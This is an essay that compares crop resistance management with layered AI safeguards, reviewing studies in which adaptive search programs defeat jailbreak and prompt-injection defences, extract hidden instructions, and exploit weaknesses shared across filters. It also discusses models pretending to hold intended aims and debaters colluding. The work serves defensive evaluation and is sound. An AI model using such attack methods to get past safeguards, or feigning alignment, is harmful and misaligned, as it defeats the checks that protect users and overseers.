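A new virulent strain is usually rare and local at first, so a good survey can find it before it spreads. In Oregon, a wheat variety called Gene lost its resistance to a leaf disease before the variety covered more than 15 per cent of the area. Mundt and colleagues tracked the loss by comparing disease on Gene with disease on a susceptible variety in the same year, so that they wouldn't mistake a wet year, when all wheat has more disease, for a failure of resistance. They used the same comparison to show that the partial resistance of another variety, Madsen, was eroding more slowly.

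A developer could copy this method by testing new attacks on both the protected chatbot and an unprotected version. If the success rate rises on both, attackers may have become better at asking for useful answers. If it rises only on the protected version, a safeguard is probably failing.

Finding no resistance-breaking strains in one place is weak evidence of what is happening elsewhere. INRAE's *How does downy mildew outsmart grapevine resistance?* (2026) reports that mildew in several European wine regions overcame resistance by losing pieces of the genes that vines detect, and that it also gained virulence by breeding with strains from North America. A developer that finds one jailbreak should likewise expect other people to have found it independently or brought in a similar one from another company's model.

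Attackers who plan make surveillance harder. Infected leaves are visible, but a successful jailbreak may look like an ordinary conversation, especially if the filter did not flag it. The attacker can also save a working jailbreak until it is most useful. Developers therefore have to actively search for weaknesses, by attacking their own systems and paying outsiders to report any they find. Searching is more useful to developers than to farmers in one respect, because developers can repair a hosted chatbot quickly.

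### Rotation needs the attacker to lose ground

Alternating crops with resistance genes A and B works only if strains that overcome A become less common while B is in the field. This can happen if virulence against A slows the pathogen's reproduction, or if those strains can't infect plants with B. In the pepper trial, worms that had overcome the weaker gene entered the roots of plants with the stronger one and died there without reproducing, so each year of the stronger gene reduced their numbers. Djian-Caporalino and colleagues say rotation succeeded because of this trapping effect and because virulence against one gene didn't help against the other.

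Other pathogens may not decline so easily. Mundt and colleagues wrote that nearly all models assume virulence puts a pathogen at a disadvantage, although there was little evidence that it usually does. Even when a mutation does slow a pathogen, later mutations may remove the disadvantage, as has happened in antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

Timing can also work against the grower. In the simulations by Zaffaroni and colleagues, a strain that could overcome both genes sometimes arose shortly before growers switched varieties. It had to compete with well-established strains until the switch, after which it could infect the new variety while most of its competitors couldn't.

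An attacker's foresight weakens rotation more than any other lesson. If a developer replaces filter A with filter B and later brings A back, an attacker who kept a jailbreak for A can use it again at once. Rotation could still help if attackers lose interest, or if the returning filter is different enough that old attacks fail. In the second case, the benefit comes from changing the filter, so the developer would do better to keep changing it than to alternate between two fixed versions.

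### Did anyone need crops to learn this?

A security engineer could object that most of this advice is familiar. Engineers already know to limit password guesses, monitor their networks, avoid depending on one product and keep attackers from studying a defence at leisure. If these rules are right for computers, the comparison with wheat adds nothing.

Deployment lessons peculiar to farming strengthen the objection, because they tend not to transfer. Growers of insecticide-producing crops leave refuges of unprotected plants so that susceptible insects survive and mate with the resistant ones. When resistance is recessive, the offspring of these pairs are susceptible. Leaving some chatbots unprotected would have no similar effect.

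The speed of planting is another example. Fabre and colleagues simulated the introduction of two-gene vines around Buzet, in south-west France. When growers replanted more than 65 per cent of plots in the first year, a strain able to overcome both genes had a 14 to 25 per cent chance of becoming established, depending on how much fitness it lost by adapting. When they replaced 3.3 per cent a year, the chance was 12 to 40 per cent. Susceptible and resistant vines then grew side by side for much longer, so new strains could arise on one and spread to the other. A developer that introduces a filter gradually doesn't have this problem, because attacks on unprotected chatbots don't accidentally turn into attacks on the filter.

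Crops provide long records of what happens when people follow or ignore the familiar advice. Bourguet cites wheats in western Europe that resisted yellow rust for more than 15 years. Researchers attributed this to combinations of several genes, while single major genes usually failed sooner. Such records can't isolate the effect of each rule, and much of the detailed evidence comes from models. The records are more useful for identifying shortcuts to avoid than for estimating how long a chatbot's safeguards will last.

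Crop research also considers how users of the same defence affect one another, which advice to a single company can miss. Fabre and colleagues describe resistance genes as common goods, because heavy use by some growers shortens the genes' useful life for everyone. They worked with a wine co-operative at Buzet that can tell its members what to plant and whose members produce 95 per cent of the area's protected-label wine. AI companies that use similar filters depend on one another in the same way. Keeping a filter private helps a company less if a competitor offers a close copy as a free download.

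## Can automated search solve the layers one at a time?

An attacker who can beat k layers one at a time needs about k/p attempts instead of 1/pᵏ, where p is the chance of getting past one layer. People can do this slowly, but a program can make hundreds of attempts overnight. If the program can also keep partial solutions, extra layers will do little to stop it.

Automated search has beaten most of the single defences that researchers have tried it on. There is less evidence about combinations of defences, and the results are more mixed.

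### How blind is a search program?

Many search programs work by variation and selection, as a rust population does, but a language model often writes the variants. Most random changes to a sentence turn it into nonsense, whereas a language model writes readable text and can adjust it based on how the last attempt failed. The search still relies partly on selection, but its variation is no longer blind, unlike mutation.

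Search can therefore be more or less blind. How much a program differs from a fungus depends on what it knows when it proposes an attack, what it learns from each failure, and how many attempts it can make.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that their search program beat one defence 76 per cent of the time without being told that the defence existed. Giving the program full details of how the defence worked raised the figure to 95 per cent, so most of its success did not depend on that knowledge.

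Feedback may matter more. Nasr and colleagues judged that with only a yes or no, the program would search almost at random, because near misses and hopeless attempts would get the same answer. They had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10 and gave the search program the grade along with the target's responses. But a search can sometimes succeed with poor feedback. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* describes successful attacks on image classifiers in which the program received only the classifier's final answer. Text is harder to search this way because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

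The number of attempts matters because a defence can look sound for a long time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's hidden instructions, with ten attempts in each round. Against one of the defences, the attacker had extracted at most a phrase from the instructions after 25 rounds, but it extracted nearly everything in round 277.

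### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defences added instructions to the model's prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used separate filters, and others relied on a check that the attacker was assumed not to know about. Most were reported to have stopped almost all attacks in their original tests.

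The team used four kinds of attack. The first uses mathematical signals from inside the model, and the second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. The third is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the variants, and the fourth uses attacks written by people. The team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

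Part of the study used 80 test cases in which an AI agent reads material containing a prompt injection. The table compares a standard fixed attack with the evolutionary search, which gave up on a case after 800 attempts. The figures show how often each attack succeeded against two models:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
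|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, even with no added defence. A developer could have added a useless filter, repeated the same attack and reported a perfect score.

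Some of the defences reduced the success of the search, especially on GPT-5 Mini, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would overcome this. Defences could also prevent a model from completing ordinary tasks. With PIGuard added, Gemini completed 39 per cent of them, down from 74 per cent.

When the search succeeded, it usually took few attempts. The median was 13 against Gemini with no added defence, and at most 110 for any combination of model and defence.

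More than 500 people also entered a contest to write prompt injections by hand, with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 comparable test cases, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each case and the search ran only once. But the best individual among those who attempted all 29 cases succeeded in 75 per cent, still slightly more than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and attackers now have stronger models.

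Most of the contest entries failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with one of the simpler defences, only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of submissions worked. At 0.2 per cent, an attacker would need 500 submissions on average. If the developer closed an account after 20 failures, the attacker would use up about 25 accounts. Many entrants were inexperienced, so an expert would probably need fewer.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they mostly tested one defence at a time. Their results are strong evidence that a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still be weak, but they don't show that a limit on attempts would fail or that several defences together would be as easy to break as one.

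Most of the filters tested were also small models, much simpler than the classifiers that protect leading chatbots. Those classifiers are harder to beat, but the automated attack that the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 can beat them.

### Do the delays add or multiply?

Nasr and colleagues argue that stacking more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. Their results allow a rough check of this, because they tried several filters on both the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a version with extra training to resist prompt injection.

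Without a filter, the median successful search took 14 attempts against the ordinary model and 37 against the trained one, so the training added 23 attempts. A filter called PromptGuard raised the ordinary model's figure from 14 to 22, adding 8. If the two delays simply add, the trained model with the filter should take 14 + 23 + 8, or 45 attempts. If they multiply, it should take 37 × 22/14, or about 58. Here are the same calculations for three filters:

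| Filter | Ordinary model | Trained model, if delays add | Trained model, if delays multiply | Trained model, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 22 | 45 | 58 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 22 | 45 | 58 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 45 | 68 | 119 | 93 |

In all three cases, the search took longer than it would have if the delays had simply added up. The search program also received each filter's score and whether the filter had flagged the attempt, which should make it easier to work in stages. So the combined defences kept some of their multiplying effect even under conditions that favoured the attacker.

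One possible reason is that the program evaluated each attack as a whole and wasn't designed to solve one layer and then the next. Another is that a change that gets an attack past the filter may make it less effective on the model. The figures are too rough to distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out the cases in which the search never succeeded, more than a third of the total for PIGuard.

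Even when the effects of the layers multiply, they add little protection if each layer is weak. Training made the search take 2.6 times as long, and the filters made it take 1.6 to 3.2 times as long. Multiplying such small factors produces about a hundred attempts, which a program can make very quickly. In crops, by contrast, each extra gene in a pyramid can divide the number of successful mutants by 100,000.

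Deep and colleagues tested a larger combination of five defences. Their attacker beat each defence on its own, in 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds. Against all five together, 5,000 attempts over 500 rounds produced 23 small leaks, none of which contained a secret.

The test was too short to show whether the delays from each layer multiplied or only added up. An attacker who beat the five defences one at a time, taking as long over each as before, would need 696 rounds, so the combination would have survived 500 rounds in either case. A test of several thousand rounds could have distinguished between these possibilities.

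The attacker's best score stayed near zero for most of each run, then jumped to almost complete success in a single round. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar jump against one of the defences they tested, though progress against others was smoother. This pattern looks more like a search for one lucky attempt than a steady climb. It fits poorly with a program that solves one part of a defence, saves the solution and moves on to the next.

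### How much does adapting add?

An adaptive attack changes to suit each defence, unlike a fixed attack. Comparing the two on the same defences should show how much an attacker gains by learning, but the result depends heavily on how good the fixed attack was.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, developed a defence called the Sanitizer, in which a language model rewrites whatever an agent reads so as to remove hidden instructions. In a widely used set of tests, no attack got past it. The researchers then attacked it themselves in three steps, using each step only on the cases where the earlier ones had failed. They did the same to PromptArmor, an existing defence that also uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which each step brought the first success:

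| Defence | Existing fixed attacks | Stronger fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

Success against PromptArmor rose from 8 per cent in the first column to 75.5 per cent in the last, but nearly all of the rise came from the middle step, in which the attacks followed templates written in advance, rather than from adapting. PromptArmor's low initial figure was mostly due to a weak test. Adapting mattered more against the Sanitizer, where it accounted for over half of the successes. Since the researchers were testing their own defence, an outsider might have found more ways past it.

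*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison using AI agents that browse websites. The attacker controlled part of a web page and tried to make the agent log in, grant a permission or download a file. Some agents saw only an image of the page, while others also saw its code. A fixed attacker used the same pages against every defence. An adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and had at most ten attempts to improve each page.

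The adaptive attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on average against both types of agent. But the fixed attacks had already averaged 81 per cent against agents that could read the code and 78 per cent against those that couldn't. Most of the defences barely worked to begin with, so adapting had little left to add. It made a large difference to only three of them:

| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
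|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (checks the image for signs of an attack) | Image and code | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Image only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | Image and code | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction | Image only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (shows the agent examples of safe behaviour) | Image only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard had looked by far the strongest, but an incidental visual feature of the test pages, not the deception itself, triggered nearly all of its alarms. Its advantage mostly disappeared once the attacker could redesign the pages.

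The fixed attack in this study was fairly strong. Several of the defences had stopped nearly every attack in an older set of pages, whose instructions were openly malicious. The same defence can therefore appear almost perfect, mediocre or useless, depending on the attacks the tester chooses.

The adaptive attacker used just a small language model to write the new pages, with only ten attempts at each. Limiting attempts does little to strengthen defences this weak, because any limit that ordinary users could tolerate would allow more than ten.

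DeAction can still hinder an attacker who adapts. Against agents that could read the code, adapting raised the attacker's success rate by less than four percentage points. DeAction was especially good at stopping agents from granting permissions unrelated to the user's task, and rewording a page doesn't change what the agent is about to do. But DeAction also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

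### The filter that never leaked

Deep and colleagues found one defence that their attacker never beat. A simple program checked each of the chatbot's replies and blocked any that contained text from its hidden instructions. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attempts each. Three more runs, in which they combined this filter with all the other defences, also produced no leaks. (The paper gives 15,000 attempts as the total for all six runs, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.)

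Six of the paper's seven authors work for Swept AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the seventh has a University of Michigan address. The paper recommends that companies keep AI systems that handle sensitive work away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have checked their defences. Swept AI therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that most defences fail, but less obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a simple filter that anyone could write.

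A bigger problem is that the experiment could hardly have produced any other result. Deep and colleagues counted leaks with a program that looked for exact pieces of the hidden instructions, much as the filter did, so it would probably have missed a leak that got past the filter. They acknowledge that both programs can miss a secret if the chatbot rewords or encodes it.

The filter also removed the attacker's main source of feedback. The search improved its attacks by building on those with the highest leak scores, but with the filter on, every attempt scored zero. The attacker could still read the chatbot's replies, and a different scoring method might have given it partial successes to build on.

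The filter's task was also very narrow, since it only had to recognise a password that the developer already knew. A developer can't list every explanation of how to make a weapon, so Anthropic uses trained classifiers for dangerous subjects, and these make mistakes that an attacker can search for.

Exact rules can still protect an AI agent in some situations. If a company's payment system rejects any transfer above £100, a £5,000 transfer will fail however cleverly someone has persuaded the agent to send it. In a related group of defences, the agent settles its plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out of their experiments because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the cases they had chosen. But the agent can then do fewer kinds of task, since many require it to decide what to do next based on what it has just read.

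### Thirty-two steps in a row

Improving a single message is different from planning a long attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this kind of planning with a simulated break-in to a company's computer network. The simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that it completed an average of 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May 2026 AISI published new results for both:

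| Model | First result: all 32 steps completed | Result in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts (newer version) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts each, these differences could easily be due to chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. According to AISI's index of its work, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months, so later models would probably do better.

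If a model had only one try at each step and the same chance of success every time, it would need to be 96 per cent reliable at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98 per cent reliable to finish 6 in 10. In practice, an agent can retry a failed step, and it keeps the access it has already gained, so it doesn't have to start from the beginning. These conditions make a staged search much faster than beating all the layers at once.

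They held partly because nobody was defending the network. AISI says the simulations had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Suppose an agent makes one mistake per step on average, and each mistake has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. The chance that nobody has noticed after 32 mistakes is then about 19 per cent, so a model that always finished the undefended simulation would finish only about that often.

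The results show that AI systems can carry out a long series of dependent steps when failures have few consequences for them, but not that they can do so while someone is trying to stop them. A company network is also a different target from a chatbot's safeguards. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

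### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing studies change too many things at once. An attacker with a language model usually has better ideas than a blind search, receives richer feedback and makes a different number of attempts. Researchers could separate the effects by attacking the same three layers in four ways:

| | Program learns only that the attempt failed | Program learns which layer stopped it |
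|---|---|---|
| Random changes | The closest match to rust | Shows what feedback adds by itself |
| Changes written by a language model | Shows what knowledge adds by itself | The closest match to an attacker who plans |

All four searches should have the same budget. The researchers should record the money spent as well as the number of attempts, since a language model's suggestion costs much more than a random change. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* distinguishes between measuring how far a search gets on a fixed budget and measuring how much it needs to reach a fixed goal. The second is more useful here, because the dispute is about whether the cost of beating several layers is closer to the sum or the product of the costs of beating each one. Each search would also need many runs, because Nasr and colleagues found that results vary a lot between runs.

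The layers would have to be weak enough that every search could finish. Layers that let through only one attempt in a thousand would take far too long to test. If one attempt in 20 gets past each layer, beating three at once takes 8,000 attempts and beating them in turn takes 60, a difference a laboratory could easily detect. The random search would also need to start from a collection of old attacks, since random changes to ordinary text would hardly ever produce a working one.

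If learning which layer had stopped each attempt cut the language model's search from thousands of attempts to dozens, developers would have good reason to make refusals from every layer look the same. If the search took only dozens of attempts without that information, hiding it would achieve little, and developers would need stronger layers. If the search still took thousands of attempts with full feedback, solutions to separate layers probably don't combine well. Layered safeguards would then keep much of a pyramid's protection, even against an attacker who learns from every failure.

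## Do separate safeguards fail independently?

If a single trick gets past every layer, an attacker doesn't need to defeat them one at a time. The product rule ignores this possibility, because multiplying failure rates assumes that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Independent mutations are the first condition on Bourguet's list for a durable pyramid, but AI developers rarely check whether their layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

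### What a common weakness does to the arithmetic

Suppose a chatbot has three layers that each miss 1 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. Now suppose that 0.5 per cent of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three, such as a language that none of them handles well. Those attacks always succeed, and adding a fourth layer with the same weakness wouldn't stop them. At least one attack in 200 therefore gets through, 5,000 times as many as if the layers failed independently.

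Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single technique, if they are perfectly correlated.

An attacker who tries attacks at random needs 200 attempts on average to find the weakness shared by the chatbot's three layers, and can then exploit it with every later attempt. An attacker who thinks about what the layers have in common may find it much sooner. The average correlation between layers therefore understates the danger. In the table below, each layer always misses 1 per cent of random attacks. A correlation of 0 means that one layer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, and 1 means that they always fail together.

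| Attacks that exploit a common weakness | Correlation between two layers' failures | Random attacks that pass all three layers | Success rate once an attacker knows the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 in 9,900 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 100% |

The middle row is the most worrying. Most researchers who measured a correlation of 0.01 would call the layers independent, and a test with 1,000 random attacks would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the shared weakness.

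### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers argued about whether failures are independent long before chatbots existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight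 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Going by the paper's statistics, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

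In some pairs, one program failed every test that the other failed. For example, one of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and a California program failed all of them too. The California program failed only 936 of the million tests, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. People working separately can make the same mistake because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

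Knight and Leveson also suggested that testing may catch mistakes found in only one program more easily than mistakes shared by several. If so, AI developers who test every layer against the same list of known jailbreaks have a similar problem. They would remove the weaknesses on the list but leave those that nobody had thought of, which the layers may well share.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who attacked the experiment. The original paper covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. The tests also used random inputs, whereas an attacker would search for the inputs on which eight programs failed together.

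### Do language models make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using them can make layers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even ones from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

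AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Asking several models helps less when they make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Layered safeguards usually need only one layer to recognise an attack, so a closer comparison is how often at least one model was right, which was on 98.4 per cent of the questions. All 15 failed together on the rest, about one question in 62. If each model had got half the questions wrong independently of the others, all 15 would have failed together on only about one question in 33,000.

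Attacks that transfer provide better evidence than a legal question, which isn't an attack. A jailbreak transfers when it is made for one model but also works on another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested this between 20 models that anyone can download. Models with more similar internal representations of text were more likely to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Very similar models never resisted each other's jailbreaks well, but strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models.

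Attackers can therefore practise on a model they have downloaded before attacking one they haven't. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an early case in which jailbreaks generated automatically against two small open models worked more than 45 per cent of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85 per cent on GPT-3.5. Those models are several generations old, so the rates don't show how well such attacks would work today.

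Many guard models (language models trained to spot harmful text) are built on the same few open models as ordinary chatbots. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists guards built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and *TRACE* (2026) describes two built on the same version of Qwen. A disguise that fools a Llama chatbot might therefore also fool a guard built on Llama. The transfer results make this plausible, but no published study appears to have tested it by changing only the guard's base model.

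Goel and colleagues come closest to testing this, using AI judges to mark other models' answers. Every judge was more generous to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model's as 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. If the same bias affects judgements about safety, a guard model would be most lenient towards the chatbots it most resembles.

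### A second judge or a fixed rule?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's live database. One safeguard was a fixed set of 174 text patterns that flag dangerous commands. The others were language models acting as judges. The table gives results for two pairs of safeguards:

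| Pair | Each alone missed | Both would miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges in the table came from the same company, but using judges from different companies hardly reduced the overlap. A judge from DeepSeek overlapped with judges from OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as Anthropic's judges overlapped with each other.

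Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but didn't catch a single action that had got past three judges together. The original rules did catch such actions. They stopped 17 to 28 of them, depending on which three judges were in use, compared with 0 to 13 for a fourth judge. (These figures count referring an action to a human as a miss. When Yang counted it as a catch, the rules' advantage was much smaller.)

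Yang's results support combining different kinds of safeguard, but don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. On a set of commands from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No one adapted the attacks to the safeguards, either. An attacker who knows the rules' patterns can rewrite a command so that none of them match, and then only has to get past the judge.

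Yang didn't test permission limits, but there is good reason to expect them to fail separately from a learned filter, because they don't depend on interpreting the attacker's words. The filter that blocked exact copies of a chatbot's secrets had a similar advantage, and it never leaked in Deep and colleagues' tests. But an attacker who stole one administrator's password might be able to switch off both the limits and the filter, and a developer can only forbid actions it can specify in advance.

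### Attacking the whole stack

Testing each layer separately can give the wrong result even when the tester allows for correlation. An attacker might get the same forbidden answer past two filters with a different prompt for each. This shows that both filters are vulnerable to the same request, but not that any single prompt gets past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, therefore attacked seven safeguards separately and then together. They used 100 harmful requests and an evolutionary search that knew which defences it faced. The chatbot was Vicuna-7B, an old, small model with weak defences of its own. One safeguard, a guard model, was so much stronger than the rest that they also tested the other six without it:

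| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker layers | 65% |
| Six weaker layers, estimated from separate attacks | 47% |
| Six weaker layers, attacked together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven, attacked together | 2% |

The 47 per cent estimate counted a request as answered if the attacker had got it past each of the six layers separately, so it didn't assume that the layers fail independently. Even so, when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the layers together, more than half of the predicted improvement over the best single layer disappeared.

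The extra layers also left more harmless requests unanswered. The guard model alone left 26 of 100 unanswered, including 8 that the chatbot would have refused anyway. All seven layers together left 83 unanswered, 57 more than the guard alone, and reduced successful attacks by only one point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

How well the guard worked depended on the kind of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model that rewrote its own prompts, attacks got past the guard 19 per cent of the time instead of 3, with a thirtieth of the search budget. Another filter blocked every prompt that ended in a particular machine-generated string, but none of the fluent prompts from the evolutionary search. A correlation between safeguards' failures measured with one kind of attack may therefore not hold for another.

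Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose half of all attacks are hard, and each of two filters misses 19 per cent of the hard ones and 1 per cent of the easy ones. Each filter misses 10 per cent overall, so the product rule predicts that 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. Even if the filters' failures are independent within each group, the actual figure is 1.8 per cent. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets 3.6 per cent through.

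Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences between requests explained 71 per cent of the correlation among the six weaker layers on Vicuna, but only 34 per cent on the better-defended Llama 2. They couldn't show that any particular pair of safeguards shared a flaw beyond that. Yang's corresponding estimates for the AI judges ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method. The explanation matters to a developer because replacing one filter with a different kind can remove a shared flaw, but may do little about requests that are hard for every filter.

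### Training methods with the same blind spots

If the attacker is an AI system with aims of its own, some of the layers are the methods that trained it. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In Dung and Mai's judgement, all three could fail in the same five conditions:

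- AI abilities grow far beyond the supervisor's, or jump suddenly.
- The system learns early in training to pretend that it has the intended aims.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the system behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- The system behaves well in training but not in new situations.

Pretence is the condition most like a planned attack. A system that could keep pretending would get past all three methods by doing so, without having to defeat each one separately.

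Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two methods have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose pretence but fails if the systems collude. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It is vulnerable to early pretence but not to collusion. Both methods still depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained with debate. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, identifies where a method could fail but not how often, so it can't provide the failure rates needed for a calculation like the one with three layers.

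### A few models in many places

Safeguards may also fail together when many organisations use the same few models. In the dispute over the 2003 warning about Microsoft by Daniel Geer, Bruce Schneier and others, the main objections to software diversity were its cost and the risk of a weak component. A further difficulty with AI is that the alternative models may not differ much.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of job applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this agreement between firms may be justified, since some applicants are worse qualified, but the firms' decisions weren't independent even though they could use different models.

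Attacks that transfer between models weaken the protection in a similar way. In the example of 1,000 AI agents reading the same web page, dividing them among four models limited the damage to 250 agents. If the prompt injection also has a 45 per cent chance of working on each of the other three models, it captures about 590 agents on average. Diversity then spares about 410 agents, compared with 750 if the attack works on only one model.

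Requiring two different models to approve every request stops an attacker from choosing the weaker one, but it uses more computing and causes more false refusals. Building the second model is also expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent versions of a program at roughly N times the cost of one, though it adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But versions written by similar models may contain similar mistakes. For most companies, permission limits or fixed rules are probably a cheaper way to add a truly different safeguard than another chatbot.

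### Measuring independence under attack

A developer needs to know how hard it is to find one attack that passes every layer. The most direct test is to search for one, by rewarding an attack program only when a prompt gets past all the layers and produces a harmful answer. The tester should record how many attempts this takes and compare that with the number needed to get past each layer alone.

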